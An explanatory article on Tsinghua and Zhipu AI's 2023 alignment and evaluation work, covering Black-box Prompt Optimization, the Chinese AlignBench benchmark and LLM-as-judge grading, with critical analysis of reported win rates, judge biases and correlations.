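# Black-box Prompt Optimization, AlignBench and CritiqueLLM: alignment and evaluation work from Tsinghua's CoAI group

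## The research group, its partners and the problem they took on

Black-box Prompt Optimization (BPO), AlignBench and CritiqueLLM are research projects on large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT. Researchers at Tsinghua University in Beijing and the company Zhipu AI released all three in November 2023. BPO rewrites a user's request, or prompt, to get a better answer from a model without changing the model itself. AlignBench tests how well models serve people who write to them in Chinese. CritiqueLLM is a model that grades other models' answers and explains its grades. The ACL Anthology's author page for Jiale Cheng lists all three as long papers from the 2024 meeting of the Association for Computational Linguistics.

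### Who did the work

Two Tsinghua laboratories share credit for the work. Minlie Huang's Conversational AI (CoAI) group works on dialogue and text generation, and Tsinghua University's page for Huang most prominently features an early chatbot that took account of emotion. The group's safety work before 2023 included a dataset of chatbot replies that are harmful only in context. The Knowledge Engineering Group (KEG) says on THUDM, its page for published models and code, that it started with social networks and graphs, and it now describes itself as the builder of the ChatGLM family of language models. Jie Tang is a professor there, and Yuxiao Dong is an associate professor, according to the department's page, Tsinghua University's *Yuxiao DONG*.

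Zhipu AI, which develops the ChatGLM models commercially, was set up in 2019 to bring Tsinghua research to market, according to Sina's *智谱AI上市首日涨超13%,四川籍创始人已在川落地两大AI项目* (2026). Tang founded the company and, according to Caixin's *【商圈】智谱三杰* (2026), is its chief scientist. Known abroad as Z.ai, it listed in Hong Kong in January 2026 and finished raising around US$5 billion in September, according to TechNode's *Z.ai completes around US$5 billion financing for next-generation GLM models* (2026).

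CoAI's Huang is the corresponding author, the person who answers for a paper, of *Black-Box Prompt Optimization* (BPO; Cheng, Liu and colleagues, 2023) and *CRITIQUELLM* (Ke, Wen and colleagues, 2023). *AlignBench* (Liu, Lei and colleagues, 2023) should not be credited to CoAI alone, because its corresponding authors are Dong and Tang of KEG, though Huang and five other CoAI members are co-authors. Seven of BPO's eight authors also co-wrote the other two papers.

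Jiale Cheng worked on BPO as an intern at Zhipu, and six authors of AlignBench and six of CritiqueLLM were also interns there. Zhipu paid for BPO's computing and its use of commercial models, and for CritiqueLLM's computing and human annotation. The AlignBench acknowledgements list public research grants and a foundation prize but not Zhipu, although three of the paper's authors give the company as their only affiliation. These ties matter because AlignBench ranks ChatGLM models, among others, and CritiqueLLM is a retrained ChatGLM.

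### Late 2023: closed models and exam papers

The best models of the time, OpenAI's GPT-4 and Anthropic's Claude 2, ran on their makers' servers. They were black boxes to their users, who could send text through a programming interface and read the output but could not see or change the parameters, the billions of numbers that training adjusts.

That was awkward, because the standard ways of making a model more helpful work by changing its parameters. Two of them recur throughout these papers. Both start from preference data: prompts with two or more answers, which people or another model have marked as better or worse. With proximal policy optimization (PPO), developers first train a second model, the reward model, to predict which answers people would prefer. The language model then writes answers, the reward model scores them, and the algorithm moves the parameters in small steps towards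 answers that score higher, usually with a penalty for drifting far from the starting point. Direct preference optimization (DPO) does without the reward model. Take a prompt $x$ with a preferred answer $y^+$ and a rejected answer $y^-$. Write $\pi$ for the probability that the model in training gives to an answer, and $\pi_0$ for the probability before training began. DPO changes the parameters so as to raise

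$$\log\frac{\pi(y^+|x)}{\pi_0(y^+|x)} - \log\frac{\pi(y^-|x)}{\pi_0(y^-|x)}$$

In words, the good answer should gain more ground than the bad one.

Cheng and colleagues had three complaints about this family of methods. First, training costs rise with model size, and reinforcement learning, which PPO uses, is unstable. Second, nobody outside OpenAI or Anthropic could apply either method to those companies' closed models. Third, nobody can tell from the altered parameters what the model has learned about people's preferences. The second complaint is the strongest. DPO partly answers the first by dropping the reward model and reinforcement learning, but it cannot help a user who has no access to the parameters.

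The other difficulty was measurement. The established Chinese tests, C-Eval with 13,948 questions and CMMLU with 11,528, were exams that scored a model by the share it got right. Liu and colleagues objected that such tests hardly cover what users want and can even fail to distinguish a model tuned to be helpful from a base model, which has only learned to continue text.

An English example shows how that can happen. In *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena*, Zheng, Chiang and colleagues (2023) asked two models an exam question about what follows when the US Federal Reserve buys bonds. The models were LLaMA-13B, a base model, and Vicuna-13B, a version of it that the researchers had tuned on conversations. Both answered that the money supply increases, so an exam with only that question would have scored them equally. The researchers then asked for three examples of how this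 affects daily life. Vicuna wrote about interest rates, inflation and employment, while LLaMA's three examples just repeated the exam options in longer and longer combinations.

### What "alignment" means here

All three papers use the word alignment for the gap between those two replies. Cheng and colleagues define the alignment problem as models' poor fit with "human intents", and they want to fix it by getting models to follow instructions better. In AlignBench, the word covers following instructions and giving helpful assistance. In this usage, an aligned model gives answers that people like and can use.

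In AI safety, "alignment" usually also covers a system's goals, including whether its makers would endorse them and whether it would still act on them when nobody is checking or when it could benefit from deceiving people. Superb answers to every AlignBench question would not establish whether a model is aligned in this sense. Safety in the plainer sense of refusing harmful requests is only a small part of this work. It is one of four common kinds of rewriting in BPO, and the AlignBench team deliberately excluded unsafe and sensitive queries from their question set.

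The researchers do not confuse helpfulness with the larger problem of "superalignment", which means aligning systems more capable than the people overseeing them. DBLP's publication list for Minlie Huang includes a 2025 article by Huang, Tang and others on the superalignment of superhuman intelligence. But high scores in the 2023 papers are evidence only about helpfulness.

### Models as judges

There is no answer key for grading how helpful a response is, and human graders are slow and expensive. By mid-2023, researchers had begun using strong language models to grade responses instead, which they call LLM-as-judge. The judge usually writes an explanation along with its score or verdict, and the two together make up a critique.

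Zheng and colleagues describe the main variants. In pairwise comparison, the judge sees two answers to the same question and picks the better one or declares a tie. In pointwise grading, it scores a single answer, say from 1 to 10. Pairwise comparison allows finer distinctions, but the number of pairs grows with the square of the number of models. AlignBench ranked 17 models on 683 questions, which takes 11,611 judgements with pointwise grading and would have taken 92,888 if every pair were compared.

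With either method, the judge may also get a checked reference answer. Grading without one is called reference-free. In a small trial on ten maths questions, with the two answers shown in both orders, GPT-4 accepted a wrong answer as correct in 14 of 20 judgements without a reference answer and in 3 of 20 with one. GPT-4 could solve some of these questions when asked directly, but the wrong answer it was shown had misled it.

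GPT-4's judgments agreed with people's more than 80% of the time, about as often as people agreed with one another, which was good enough to make the practice respectable. The same paper also documented three biases that matter for what follows.

Position bias is a preference for an answer because of where it appears. Zheng and colleagues had GPT-3.5 answer each question twice to get pairs of very similar answers. They then showed each pair to a judge in both orders. GPT-4 gave the same verdict both times in 65% of cases, and Claude-v1 in under 24%. The test was harsh, since even people could not always tell the answers apart. A simple remedy is to judge each pair in both orders and count a win only if the same answer wins both times. Pointwise grading avoids the problem because the judge grades one answer at a time.

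Verbosity bias is a preference for longer answers. The researchers took 23 answers containing numbered lists and padded each one by repeating the list in other words. GPT-3.5 and Claude-v1 rated the padded version higher in 91% of cases, while GPT-4 did so in 9%. In *Judging the Judges* (2026), three of five judges leaned towards longer answers, GPT-4o was close to neutral, and a Claude model leaned slightly towards shorter ones.

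The evidence on self-enhancement bias, a judge's tendency to favour answers from its own model or model family, was weaker at first. Compared with human votes, GPT-4 gave itself a 10% higher win rate and Claude-v1 gave itself a 25% higher one, but both also favoured some other models, and GPT-3.5 did not favour itself. Zheng and colleagues declined to draw a conclusion. *MM-JudgeBias* (2026) later found the bias in recent judges that handle images as well as text. Ke and colleagues list it among CritiqueLLM's limitations and know of no satisfactory cure, but advise using several judges built on different models.

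### Good rankings from unreliable grades

Researchers evaluate a judge by comparing its scores with human scores at two levels. The results can differ greatly from one level to the other.

Text-level correlation (the AlignBench paper calls it sample-level) measures how closely the judge's scores for different models' answers to the same question track the human scores, then averages the result over all questions. System-level correlation first averages each model's scores over all questions, then compares the judge's averages with the human ones. In both cases, 1 means that the two sets of scores move together perfectly and 0 means no linear relation.

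Suppose three models, A, B and C, each answer three questions. The scores here are invented.

| Question | Human scores (A, B, C) | Judge's scores (A, B, C) | Correlation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 9, 7, 5 | 7, 9, 5 | 0.5 |
| 2 | 8, 6, 4 | 8, 4, 6 | 0.5 |
| 3 | 7, 5, 3 | 9, 5, 1 | 1.0 |
| Average | 8, 6, 4 | 8, 6, 4 | |

The judge's scores are off by two points on six of the nine answers. It ranks the wrong model first on question 1 and the wrong model last on question 2. The text-level correlation is the average of the last column, about 0.67. But the judge scores each model too high on one question and too low on another, so the errors cancel. Its average score for each model equals the human average, which makes the system-level correlation 1.

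The real figures follow the same pattern. Liu and colleagues checked their GPT-4 judge on 400 questions answered by eight models and found a sample-level correlation of 0.638 and a system-level one of 0.998. The system-level figure rests on only eight points, one for each model, and the models were not hard to rank because they ranged from GPT-4 down to a small Chinese adaptation of Llama 2. In the tests that Ke and colleagues ran on AlignBench data, Baichuan2-13B-Chat judged single answers very poorly, with a text-level correlation of 0.199, but still reached 0.854 at system level. A text-level figure around 0.6 may slightly understate the judge's quality, since human graders also disagree with one another.

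Averaging removes only errors that point in different directions, a limit the table doesn't show. If a judge agreed with the human scores except that it always gave model C three points too many, its averages would be 8, 6 and 7, C would overtake B, and both correlations would be 0.5. Adding more questions would not fix this, because the error would be the same on each one. Self-enhancement bias is this kind of error, so a system-level correlation near 1 for one group of models is weak evidence that the judge will rank a new model correctly, especially if that model is related to the judge.

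### How the three works connect

All three works rely on a strong model's ability to tell a better answer from a worse one and explain the difference. To create BPO's training examples, ChatGPT compared a preferred answer with a rejected one and revised the prompt to bring out what made the preferred answer better. GPT-4 and Claude then judged whether the revised prompts helped. AlignBench is a Chinese benchmark that uses GPT-4 as the judge. CritiqueLLM is an attempt to get such judgements from a small model that anyone can run without paying OpenAI for each one. It takes most of its task categories, the style of its grading prompts, and the human-scored answers for one of its three tests from AlignBench. CritiqueLLM also learned from critiques written by GPT-4, so it could inherit blind spots in GPT-4's grading.

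## Black-box Prompt Optimization: rewriting the prompt and leaving the model alone

People often give chatbots short, vague requests, which makes the answers worse. Black-box Prompt Optimization (BPO) uses a second, small model to rewrite each request before the chatbot receives it.

### From preference data to a rewriter

Cheng and colleagues used four public datasets that pair each prompt with a better and a worse answer. They sampled 15,000 examples and kept 14,395 after filtering: 2,940 from OASST1, a crowd-sourced set of rated replies; 1,961 from HH-RLHF, which covers helpfulness and harmlessness; 4,494 from Chatbot Arena, where visitors vote between two models; and 5,000 from Alpaca-GPT4. People picked the better answers in the first three sets. GPT-4 picked them in Alpaca-GPT4, so about a third of the preferences came from the model that later judged the results.

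ChatGPT then received each prompt with both answers. It had to compare them for correctness, helpfulness and harmlessness, and rewrite the prompt so that a model would be more likely to produce something like the good one. In the paper's notation,

$$X_{opt} = LLM(X_{user}, Y_{good}, Y_{bad})$$

where $X_{user}$ is the original prompt, $Y_{good}$ and $Y_{bad}$ are the two answers, and $X_{opt}$ is the rewritten prompt. The instructions told ChatGPT to keep all the information in the original and not to copy detailed requirements out of the good answer. Without the second rule, a rewrite could simply give the good answer away.

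This step needs two answers to compare, and a new request has none. The researchers therefore trained Llama-2-7B-chat, a fairly small open model from Meta, to go straight from the original prompt to the rewritten one. Training minimised the usual next-token loss,

$$\mathcal{L} = -\frac{1}{N}\sum_{t=1}^{N}\log P(x_t \mid X_{user}, x_{<t})$$

Here $x_t$ is the $t$-th token (a word or part of one) of ChatGPT's version, $x_{<t}$ is the sequence of tokens before it, and $N$ is the number of tokens. The loss falls as the rewriter gives each $x_t$ a higher probability, so the rewriter learns to imitate ChatGPT's versions. Preferences shaped the examples, but the training doesn't check whether a rewritten prompt leads to a better answer.

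Once trained, the rewriter works with any model and can revise any single request before the model receives it. Its word choice is partly random, so it may rewrite the same request differently each time.

### What the rewriter changes

Cheng and colleagues read 500 rewrites and described four common kinds. The first adds a request for an explanation, such as asking for the steps when the prompt is to evaluate (6+2)*(2-2). The second elaborates on a prompt that is terse, unclear or full of mistakes. The third adds hints, such as a list of points to compare, including kernel design, licence and security, for a question about the differences between Linux and OpenBSD. The fourth addresses safety, for example by adding a request for safety guidelines to a prompt for a drinking game.

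Some of the safety rewrites go much further. For example, "How to hot wire a car" becomes a question about security measures for cars. For three of the four datasets, ChatGPT was instructed to make unsafe requests "completely harmless and safe under the same topic". The same instructions included preserving the user's intent, but ChatGPT could not do both for the hot-wiring question, so the user gets a helpful answer to a different question.

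### What the 22% means

The researchers tested BPO on four sets of prompts: 80 questions from Vicuna Eval, 252 from Self-Instruct Eval, 200 from Dolly, and 200 held back from BPO's own four sources. Each model answered both the original and the rewritten prompts. GPT-4 compared the two answers, shown in random order, and Claude v1.3 repeated the comparison.

The abstract gives the result as a 22% increase in win rate for ChatGPT and 10% for GPT-4. Both numbers are in fact win-rate differences (ΔWR), the percentage of comparisons won minus the percentage lost, averaged over the four sets with equal weight. The GPT-4 judge's figures for the two models are:

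| Test set | gpt-3.5-turbo: won / lost | ΔWR | GPT-4: won / lost | ΔWR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vicuna (80) | 60.0 / 31.3 | +28.7 | 41.3 / 35.0 | +6.3 |
| Self-Instruct (252) | 50.4 / 37.3 | +13.1 | 39.7 / 37.7 | +2.0 |
| Dolly (200) | 55.0 / 29.0 | +26.0 | 51.0 / 23.0 | +28.0 |
| BPO-test (200) | 51.0 / 31.0 | +20.0 | 39.0 / 35.0 | +4.0 |
| Average | | +22.0 | | +10.1 |

With rewritten prompts, gpt-3.5-turbo won about 54% of comparisons, lost 32% and tied the rest. That is a solid improvement, but the "22% increase in the win rate" is the difference between the win and loss rates, not a rise from 50% to 72%.

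The GPT-4 result is less robust because Dolly supplies about 70% of the total, while the other three sets average +4.1. Claude's verdicts follow the same pattern, with +24 on Dolly and between +2 and +8 elsewhere, so the imbalance isn't specific to one judge.

Sampling error makes the small differences hard to interpret. If each question scores +1 for a win, 0 for a tie and −1 for a loss, the standard deviation of a single score is about 0.9, which gives a standard error of about 10 points on Vicuna Eval's 80 questions. The 95% interval extends about 20 points either way, from +9 to +49 for gpt-3.5-turbo and from −13 to +25 for GPT-4. The larger sets have margins of 11 or 12 points. GPT-4's gain is therefore clear on Dolly but could be zero on each of the others.

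The effect is at least consistent in direction. Claude 2 gained 8.8 points, Google's text-bison gained 20.5, and the Llama 2 and Vicuna chat models gained between 13 and 19. All of them also came out ahead on average when Claude was the judge.

### BPO against PPO and DPO

Cheng and colleagues write that BPO outperforms both PPO and DPO in tests on the 7B and 13B versions of Vicuna, an open chat model.

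The claim holds against PPO, with differences of +13.8 for the smaller model and +7.9 for the larger. But PPO had improved on the original models by only 7.0 and 8.7 points after a single pass through the data, so a better-tuned run might have been harder to beat.

BPO tied with DPO (+0.2 and +0.9). The smaller DPO model beat BPO by 11.5 points on Self-Instruct Eval. DPO also gained slightly more over the untouched models (+20.4 and +18.1) than BPO did (+18.5 and +13.1).

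BPO also helps models already trained with DPO. With BPO's prompts, DPO models beat the same models without them by 12.8 and 11.2 points. DPO training evidently had not taught the models to fill in everything a vague request leaves out. For anyone who can train a model, BPO is therefore better used alongside DPO than in place of it.

### Where the gain comes from

To test whether the preference data mattered, the researchers had gpt-3.5-turbo rewrite prompts directly, without seeing any good or bad answers. Its rewrites had an average ΔWR of +4.6, against +22.0 for BPO's. On Vicuna Eval they did nearly as well as BPO's (+26.3 against +28.7), but on Self-Instruct they made answers worse (−18.7). BPO may have learned from the preference data when to leave a prompt alone. But the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of that data, because BPO's rewriter was also trained on thousands of examples,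 while gpt-3.5-turbo was only following an instruction. A cleaner test would train the same Llama model on rewrites that ChatGPT had made without seeing the answers.

Llama-2-13B with BPO also beat Llama-2-70B without it, by 11.9 points according to GPT-4 and 8.7 according to Claude. On Vicuna Eval, however, the smaller model won 61% to 39% with GPT-4 as the judge but lost 46% to 54% with Claude. BPO can make up for a smaller model only when the larger one doesn't use it too, since Llama-2-70B with BPO's prompts beat its own answers to the original prompts by 16.8 points.

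BPO can also improve training data. This use produced the largest gains in the paper, though it requires changing the model's parameters. The researchers started with Alpaca, a set of 52,000 instructions with answers from OpenAI's text-davinci-003. They rewrote the instructions, had text-davinci-003 answer the new versions, and trained the first-generation LLaMA models on the results. The 13B model beat its counterpart trained on the original Alpaca by 53.8 points, and on Vicuna Eval it won 93.8% of comparisons and lost 1.2%. Training on only 1,000 of the new examples beat training on the full original set by 36.5 points.

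The last comparison was with OPRO, in which a language model proposes an instruction for a whole task, scores it on examples and tries again. The researchers ran OPRO for 200 steps on each of Dolly's eight categories, with gpt-3.5-turbo as the model. OPRO lowered scores in more than half of the categories, while BPO raised them in most. One of OPRO's final prompts for summarisation was "Can you summarize the advantages and disadvantages of this technique?", which only makes sense for a passage about a technique. The comparison supports rewriting each request separately, but it is less fair as a judgment of OPRO, because no single instruction suits every question in a category like general question answering.

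### One question, five rewrites

Cheng and colleagues tested whether repeated rewriting helps more than a single rewrite by feeding BPO's output back into it five times on Vicuna Eval. The win-rate difference for gpt-3.5-turbo grew over the first four rounds and fell slightly in the fifth. Their example is a question about what would have happened if Alan Turing had not cracked the Enigma code during the Second World War.

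The first round only tidies the wording into a question about "the consequences". The second adds the war's duration, its impact and the Holocaust as aspects to cover, which is defensible, though the user did not ask for them. Round three turns the prompt into a request for a detailed analysis that includes a longer war, more casualties and "the likelihood of the Holocaust". The last phrase makes little sense, because the Holocaust took place in the real history, in which Turing succeeded. Round four changes nothing. Round five produces an instruction to consider events that might have followed if the code had not been cracked "and the Holocaust could have been prevented". The prompt now suggests that the codebreakers' failure might have saved the victims, a premise the user never included.

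The researchers, who say they cherry-picked the example, present the final version as more specific and complete. It is, but it has also drifted from what the user wanted to know, which a judge that rewards thorough answers can easily miss.

The researchers' own list of errors includes milder cases of the same thing. A request to open a discussion on "a given topic" becomes one about the future of artificial intelligence, and a request for a short essay on the war becomes a request for a detailed one. BPO also drops a passage about dolphins that the model was supposed to take its facts from. When the task is to summarise a text, the rewriter tends to alter the text as well, which they attribute to a lack of long prompts in the training data.

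The paper also admits a weakness in mathematics, where the rewriter doesn't seem to have learned how to improve prompts. This is in tension with the paper's reported average gain of more than 10 points on closed tasks, which include mathematics, reasoning and coding.

### Better answers or longer ones

Most of BPO's rewrites ask for more steps, aspects or detail. This is likely to make the answers longer, and model judges may favour length for its own sake. Cheng and colleagues instructed GPT-4 to ignore length, but they report no length-controlled score or human evaluation, so their results cannot show how much of the gain comes from longer answers.

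Zheng, Liang and colleagues (2024), in *PAS*, tested BPO on six models with AlpacaEval 2.0, which gives both a raw score and one corrected for answer length. With BPO, GPT-4-turbo's raw score rose from 46.1 to 54.7, but its corrected score rose only from 55.0 to 55.3, so length explains nearly all of its gain. Length explains none of the gain for the older GPT-4. Across all six models, the average gain was 4.0 points raw and 2.1 corrected. On Arena-Hard, a set of 500 difficult prompts, the average fell slightly, from 49.6 to 49.2. *PAS* proposes a rival method, which adds a hint to the prompt and leaves the user's words intact, so the researchers had no reason to flatter BPO. Their figures still show a modest real benefit on most of the models.

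In *P-Aligner*, Song, Gao and colleagues (2025) reran BPO's four test sets and compared each model's answers with GPT-4o's. GPT-4-turbo won about 7% of the time with the original prompts, 22% with BPO's and 58% with those from the researchers' own, smaller rewriter. These win rates are not corrected for length. To train their rewriter, they searched through many versions of each prompt and kept those whose answers a reward model scored highest. BPO's training has no such check on results. Both rewriters helped less on Arena-Hard, and the researchers suggest that its prompts are already specific enough to leave little room for improvement.

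Prompt rewriting may also help stronger models less. Zhou, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Effectiveness of Black-Box Prompt Optimization as the Scale of LLMs*, ran the released BPO rewriter on DeepSeek V3 and Gemini 2.0 Flash. Accuracy rose by 0.4 and 0.6 points respectively in classifying film reviews, and fell by 0.8 and 0.6 points in sorting news stories. With 500 test examples, each change amounts to two to four answers. Scores for summarising and simplifying text changed by half a point or less.

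The same researchers found that gains shrank as models grew. In classifying film reviews, the improvement was 12% for the 7B version of Qwen 2.5, 5.9% for the 72B version and 1.1% for the 671B DeepSeek V3. They measured this with EvoPrompt, which evolves one prompt for a whole task, rather than with BPO. BPO's own results are mixed. The gain was almost the same for Llama 2 at 7B, 13B and 70B (+17.4, +18.1 and +16.8), but GPT-4 gained less than half as much as gpt-3.5-turbo. Classification is also a poor test of BPO, which is meant for open-ended requests, where a rewriter has more to add. These results don't show how much BPO would help models trained to reason at length before answering, which Zhou and colleagues left out.

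### The model underneath

BPO's safety rewrites apply only to prompts that go through the rewriter. A prompt sent straight to the model can still produce the same harmful answers as before, whereas training can change the model's own behaviour. Cheng and colleagues also do not measure safety separately, so the size of any safety gain is unknown even when the rewriter is used.

A simple piece of bookkeeping from Trivedi, Chakraborty and colleagues, in *Align-Pro*, shows a more general limit. Let $R$ be the average reward for a model's answers, a number that stands for how much people like them. Rearranged slightly, their split of the gap between rewriting and ideal training is

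$$R_{tuned} - R_{rewritten} = (R_{tuned} - R_{frozen}) - (R_{rewritten} - R_{frozen})$$

The first bracket is how far the unchanged model falls short of an ideally trained one on the original prompts, and rewriting the prompts doesn't change it. The second is the gain from rewriting. A rewriter can close the gap only to the extent that a different prompt gets better answers from the same model, so it cannot add an ability or moral restraint that the model lacks.

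Black-box Prompt Optimization doesn't need access to a model's weights, and it can use the same prompt rewriter for every model, whereas PPO and DPO require training each model separately.

Cheng and colleagues also argue that BPO is easier to interpret, because anyone can read the prompt before and after it is rewritten. Their error analysis supports this, since they traced the lengthened essay request to training examples in which the preferred answer had ignored a limit in the prompt. Comparing the two prompts does not show why a given change improves the answer, but a user can see the change and reject it.

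### Later uses and successors

BPO assumes that a model answers once. Many systems now sample several answers and take the most common one, which can change which prompt is best. Mahmud, Nakamura and colleagues (2026), in *Inference-Aware Prompt Optimization for Aligning Black-Box Large Language Models*, give an example with two questions. Prompt 1 leads to the right answer 40% of the time on the first question and 90% on the second, an average of 65%. Prompt 2 leads to the right answer 62% of the time on both, so prompt 1 is better when the model answers once. With a majority vote over ten answers, prompt 1's average drops to about 63%, because voting makes a wrong answer to the first question even more likely, and prompt 2's rises to about 77%. Their method therefore chooses the prompt and the number of samples together. They name BPO among the methods that ignore this problem, though they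 did not test BPO.

Lingam, Golatkar and colleagues (2026), in *EXECTUNE*, trained a 1.7B model as a guide that writes a strategy for Claude 3.5 Haiku to follow, instead of rewriting the request. Haiku's accuracy on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, rose from 70.9% to 93.6% with the trained guide, compared with 73.5% with an untrained one. Training rewarded strategies that Haiku could carry out and penalised those that made it perform worse than it did with no guide. The guide is less general because it is fitted to one model and one kind of task.

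The original rewriter is still in use, sometimes for purposes its makers did not intend. Song, Cheng and colleagues (2026) used it in *MAGA-Bench* as one of four steps in producing machine text that is harder to tell from human writing, to test and train detectors. BPO alone lowered the detectors' average score from 71.4 to 68.1, on a scale where 50 is guessing and 100 is perfect. They also say that BPO always adds information to a prompt, whereas Cheng and colleagues had said that it tends to leave good prompts as they are.

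Jiale Cheng and others from the original team have since applied the idea to video. In *VPO* (Cheng, Lyu and colleagues, 2025), they criticise existing video-prompt rewriters for distorting the user's intent, and they require rewrites to be accurate as well as harmless and helpful. GPT-4o critiques and corrects the training examples against those three criteria. They then train the rewriter with DPO on two kinds of pairs: a faulty rewrite and its corrected version, and two rewrites whose videos received different scores from a reward model. The video scores give VPO information about the results of its rewrites, which BPO lacked.

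On 500 test requests, GPT-4o classified 4.8% of VPO's rewrites as imprecise, compared with 8.6% of its own. Unlike BPO, VPO also had a human evaluation. With the video model CogVideoX-5B, people preferred videos made from VPO's rewrites to those made from the original requests by 37.5 points, and to those made with the model's official rewriter by 14. Optimising only for video quality made the output less safe than skipping the optimisation stage, but adding the comparison of texts reversed the decline in safety.

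VPO still handles unsafe requests the same way. When a prompt asks for a hospital room with exposed wounds and a floor slick with blood, VPO instead describes a calm, sterile ward with caring staff. The team's definition of accuracy includes an exception for safety.

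## AlignBench: grading how well models serve users in Chinese

AlignBench consists of 683 questions in Chinese, each with a reference answer, and a prompt with instructions for GPT-4 to grade a model's answers from 1 to 10. The best-known tests that used a model as judge, AlpacaEval and MT-Bench, were in English. MT-Bench had only 80 questions and applied the same criteria to all of them. Liu and colleagues wanted a larger Chinese test with criteria suited to each kind of task.

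### The questions and their reference answers

Most of the questions came from people using ChatGLM, Zhipu's online chat service, and researchers supplied some harder problems. The team kept requests that set a definite task, were clearly worded and looked difficult for most models. They sorted them into eight categories:

| Category | Questions | Typical tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Professional knowledge | 124 | Physics, law, history, music |
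| Role play | 116 | Answering as a celebrity, a friend or a professional |
| Mathematics | 112 | School arithmetic to university calculus |
| Logical reasoning | 92 | Puzzles and proofs |
| Writing | 75 | Emails, reports, stories, poems |
| Fundamental language ability | 68 | Translation, summaries, extracting information |
| Advanced Chinese understanding | 58 | Characters, idioms, culture and history |
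| Open-ended questions | 38 | Opinions and advice |

One mathematics question describes a string of beads that repeats the pattern two red, three green, four yellow, and asks for the colour of the 600th bead. The reference answer from Liu and colleagues shows the working. Each group has nine beads, and 600 divided by 9 is 66 with 6 left over, so the bead is the sixth in its group, which is yellow.

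Annotators found it too hard to write such answers from scratch, so GPT-4 drafted them. People checked and corrected the drafts, but some mistakes got through. One question was which country bordering China has the highest GDP, and the reference answer was Japan, which has no land border with China. When a model correctly answered India, GPT-4 marked the answer wrong because it differed from the reference. GPT-4 also answered India when the researchers asked it directly.

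Version 1.1 of the dataset added manual corrections and sources for factual answers, according to *AlignBench by THUDM*, SourcePulse's third-party summary of the project. For each question that depends on factual knowledge, annotators recorded the URL of a reliable web page and a quotation from it. A quotation listing China's land neighbours, for example, would have exposed the mistake about Japan.

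A correct reference answer can still be too short. For a question about when the modern Olympics began, the reference was just "1896". One model gave the right year but added that more than thirty countries had taken part. According to the paper, the number was 13. GPT-4 had no figure to check this against, so it credited the answer for its extra background and gave it 9 out of 10.

The last step was to remove easy questions. GPT-3.5, ChatGLM and Sparkdesk (a chatbot from the Chinese company iFlytek) answered every candidate question, and GPT-4 scored their answers. The team discarded the half of the questions with the highest average scores. The remaining questions come from real use but are harder than what people usually ask a chatbot.

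### How GPT-4 grades an answer

The judge is gpt-4-0613, the June 2023 version of GPT-4. It receives the question, the reference answer and the model's answer. It has to list the answer's shortcomings compared with the reference, then discuss and score several dimensions one at a time before giving an overall score.

GPT-4 grades every answer on factual correctness and on how well it meets the user's needs, and is instructed to let these two dominate the overall score. The other dimensions depend on the task. GPT-4 also grades mathematics and logic on coherence and completeness, and writing and role play on coherence, creativity and richness. It grades open-ended questions on creativity and whether the advice is responsible, and the other three categories on clarity and completeness.

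The prompt also sets out what the overall scores mean:

| Score | Description |
|---|---|
| 1–2 | Irrelevant, fundamentally wrong or harmful |
| 3–4 | No serious errors, but poor and of little use to the user |
| 5–6 | Mostly does what the user asked, with weaknesses on some dimensions |
| 7–8 | About as good as the reference answer |
| 9–10 | Clearly better than the reference answer and close to full marks on every dimension |

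The reference answer counts as an 8, which gives the scale a fixed point. With these score bands, GPT-4 gave far fewer 9s and 10s than with a plain prompt, and its scores were spread more like those of human graders.

Liu and colleagues illustrate the method with a question about the value of $\int_0^1 x^n\,dx$, which is $1/(n+1)$. One model worked through five values of $n$, got the first one wrong, and finished with a supposed proof of a formula that gives $1/n$. With a plain prompt, GPT-4 described this as a minor error and gave the answer a 7. With the AlignBench prompt, it gave 2 each for correctness, meeting the user's needs and completeness, 6 for coherence, and 3 overall.

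The researchers present this as a case of reduced verbosity bias. One chosen example can't establish that, but it shows how the method could help, since a long, orderly answer can't easily make up for a separate low mark for correctness. GPT-4 still didn't follow the bands exactly, because a fundamentally wrong answer should have received at most 2.

### The overall score and the 2023 ranking

Liu and colleagues average the scores within each category and then combine the categories in two groups, reasoning and language:

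$$\text{Overall} = \frac{1}{2}\left(\frac{\text{mathematics} + \text{logic}}{2} + \frac{\text{sum of the other six}}{6}\right)$$

The newest model in the 2023 ranking, gpt-4-1106-preview, scores 7.80 in mathematics and 7.66 in logic, an average of 7.73, and averages 8.29 across the six language categories. Its overall score, 8.01, is the mean of these two averages.

Mathematics and logic therefore supply half of the score with 204 of the 683 questions, or 30%. A single logic question has four times the weight of a question about professional knowledge. The last column of this table shows what the top five models would have scored if every question had counted equally:

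| Model | Reasoning | Language | Overall | Equal weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-4-1106-preview | 7.73 | 8.29 | 8.01 | 8.17 |
| gpt-4-0613 | 7.47 | 7.59 | 7.53 | 7.60 |
| chatglm-turbo (Zhipu) | 5.00 | 7.49 | 6.24 | 6.71 |
| ERNIE Bot 3.5 (Baidu) | 5.15 | 7.13 | 6.14 | 6.49 |
| gpt-3.5-turbo-0613 | 5.35 | 6.82 | 6.08 | 6.41 |

The order stayed the same, but the gap between the older GPT-4 and the best Chinese model shrank from 1.29 points to 0.89. On language alone, the gap was only 0.10. ERNIE Bot beat both versions of GPT-4 on advanced Chinese understanding. The other twelve models scored between 3.35 and 5.83.

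Only 0.16 points separate the models in third, fourth and fifth place, which is too little to rank them reliably. Assuming scores within a category have a standard deviation of about 2.5 points, the standard error of an overall score is about 0.11.

### Does the grading match people's?

For the human check, people rated 3,200 answers from eight models to 400 questions on a scale from 1 to 5. Liu and colleagues then had GPT-4 grade the same answers with three prompts. The plain prompt was a lightly modified translation of the one from MT-Bench. The second added the score bands, and the full AlignBench prompt added the task-specific dimensions as well.

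The full prompt agreed with human graders only slightly better than the plain one. Its text-level correlation was 0.638, against 0.618. The researchers also turned the scores into comparisons between pairs of answers, left out ties, and counted how often GPT-4 and the human graders preferred the same answer. The two agreed in 75.3% of comparisons with the full prompt and 75.1% with the plain one. The system-level correlation was about 0.998 for both, so it can't show which prompt is better.

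The score bands alone reduced pairwise agreement to 72.4%. Any improvement in agreement must therefore come from the task-specific dimensions, or from combining them with the bands. The bands may still help keep scores from creeping upwards. A correlation doesn't measure this, because adding a point to every score would leave the correlation unchanged.

All three prompts included the reference answer, so the experiment doesn't show how much the reference helped. The human graders had it too, so a wrong reference answer could have misled them and GPT-4 in the same direction and inflated their agreement.

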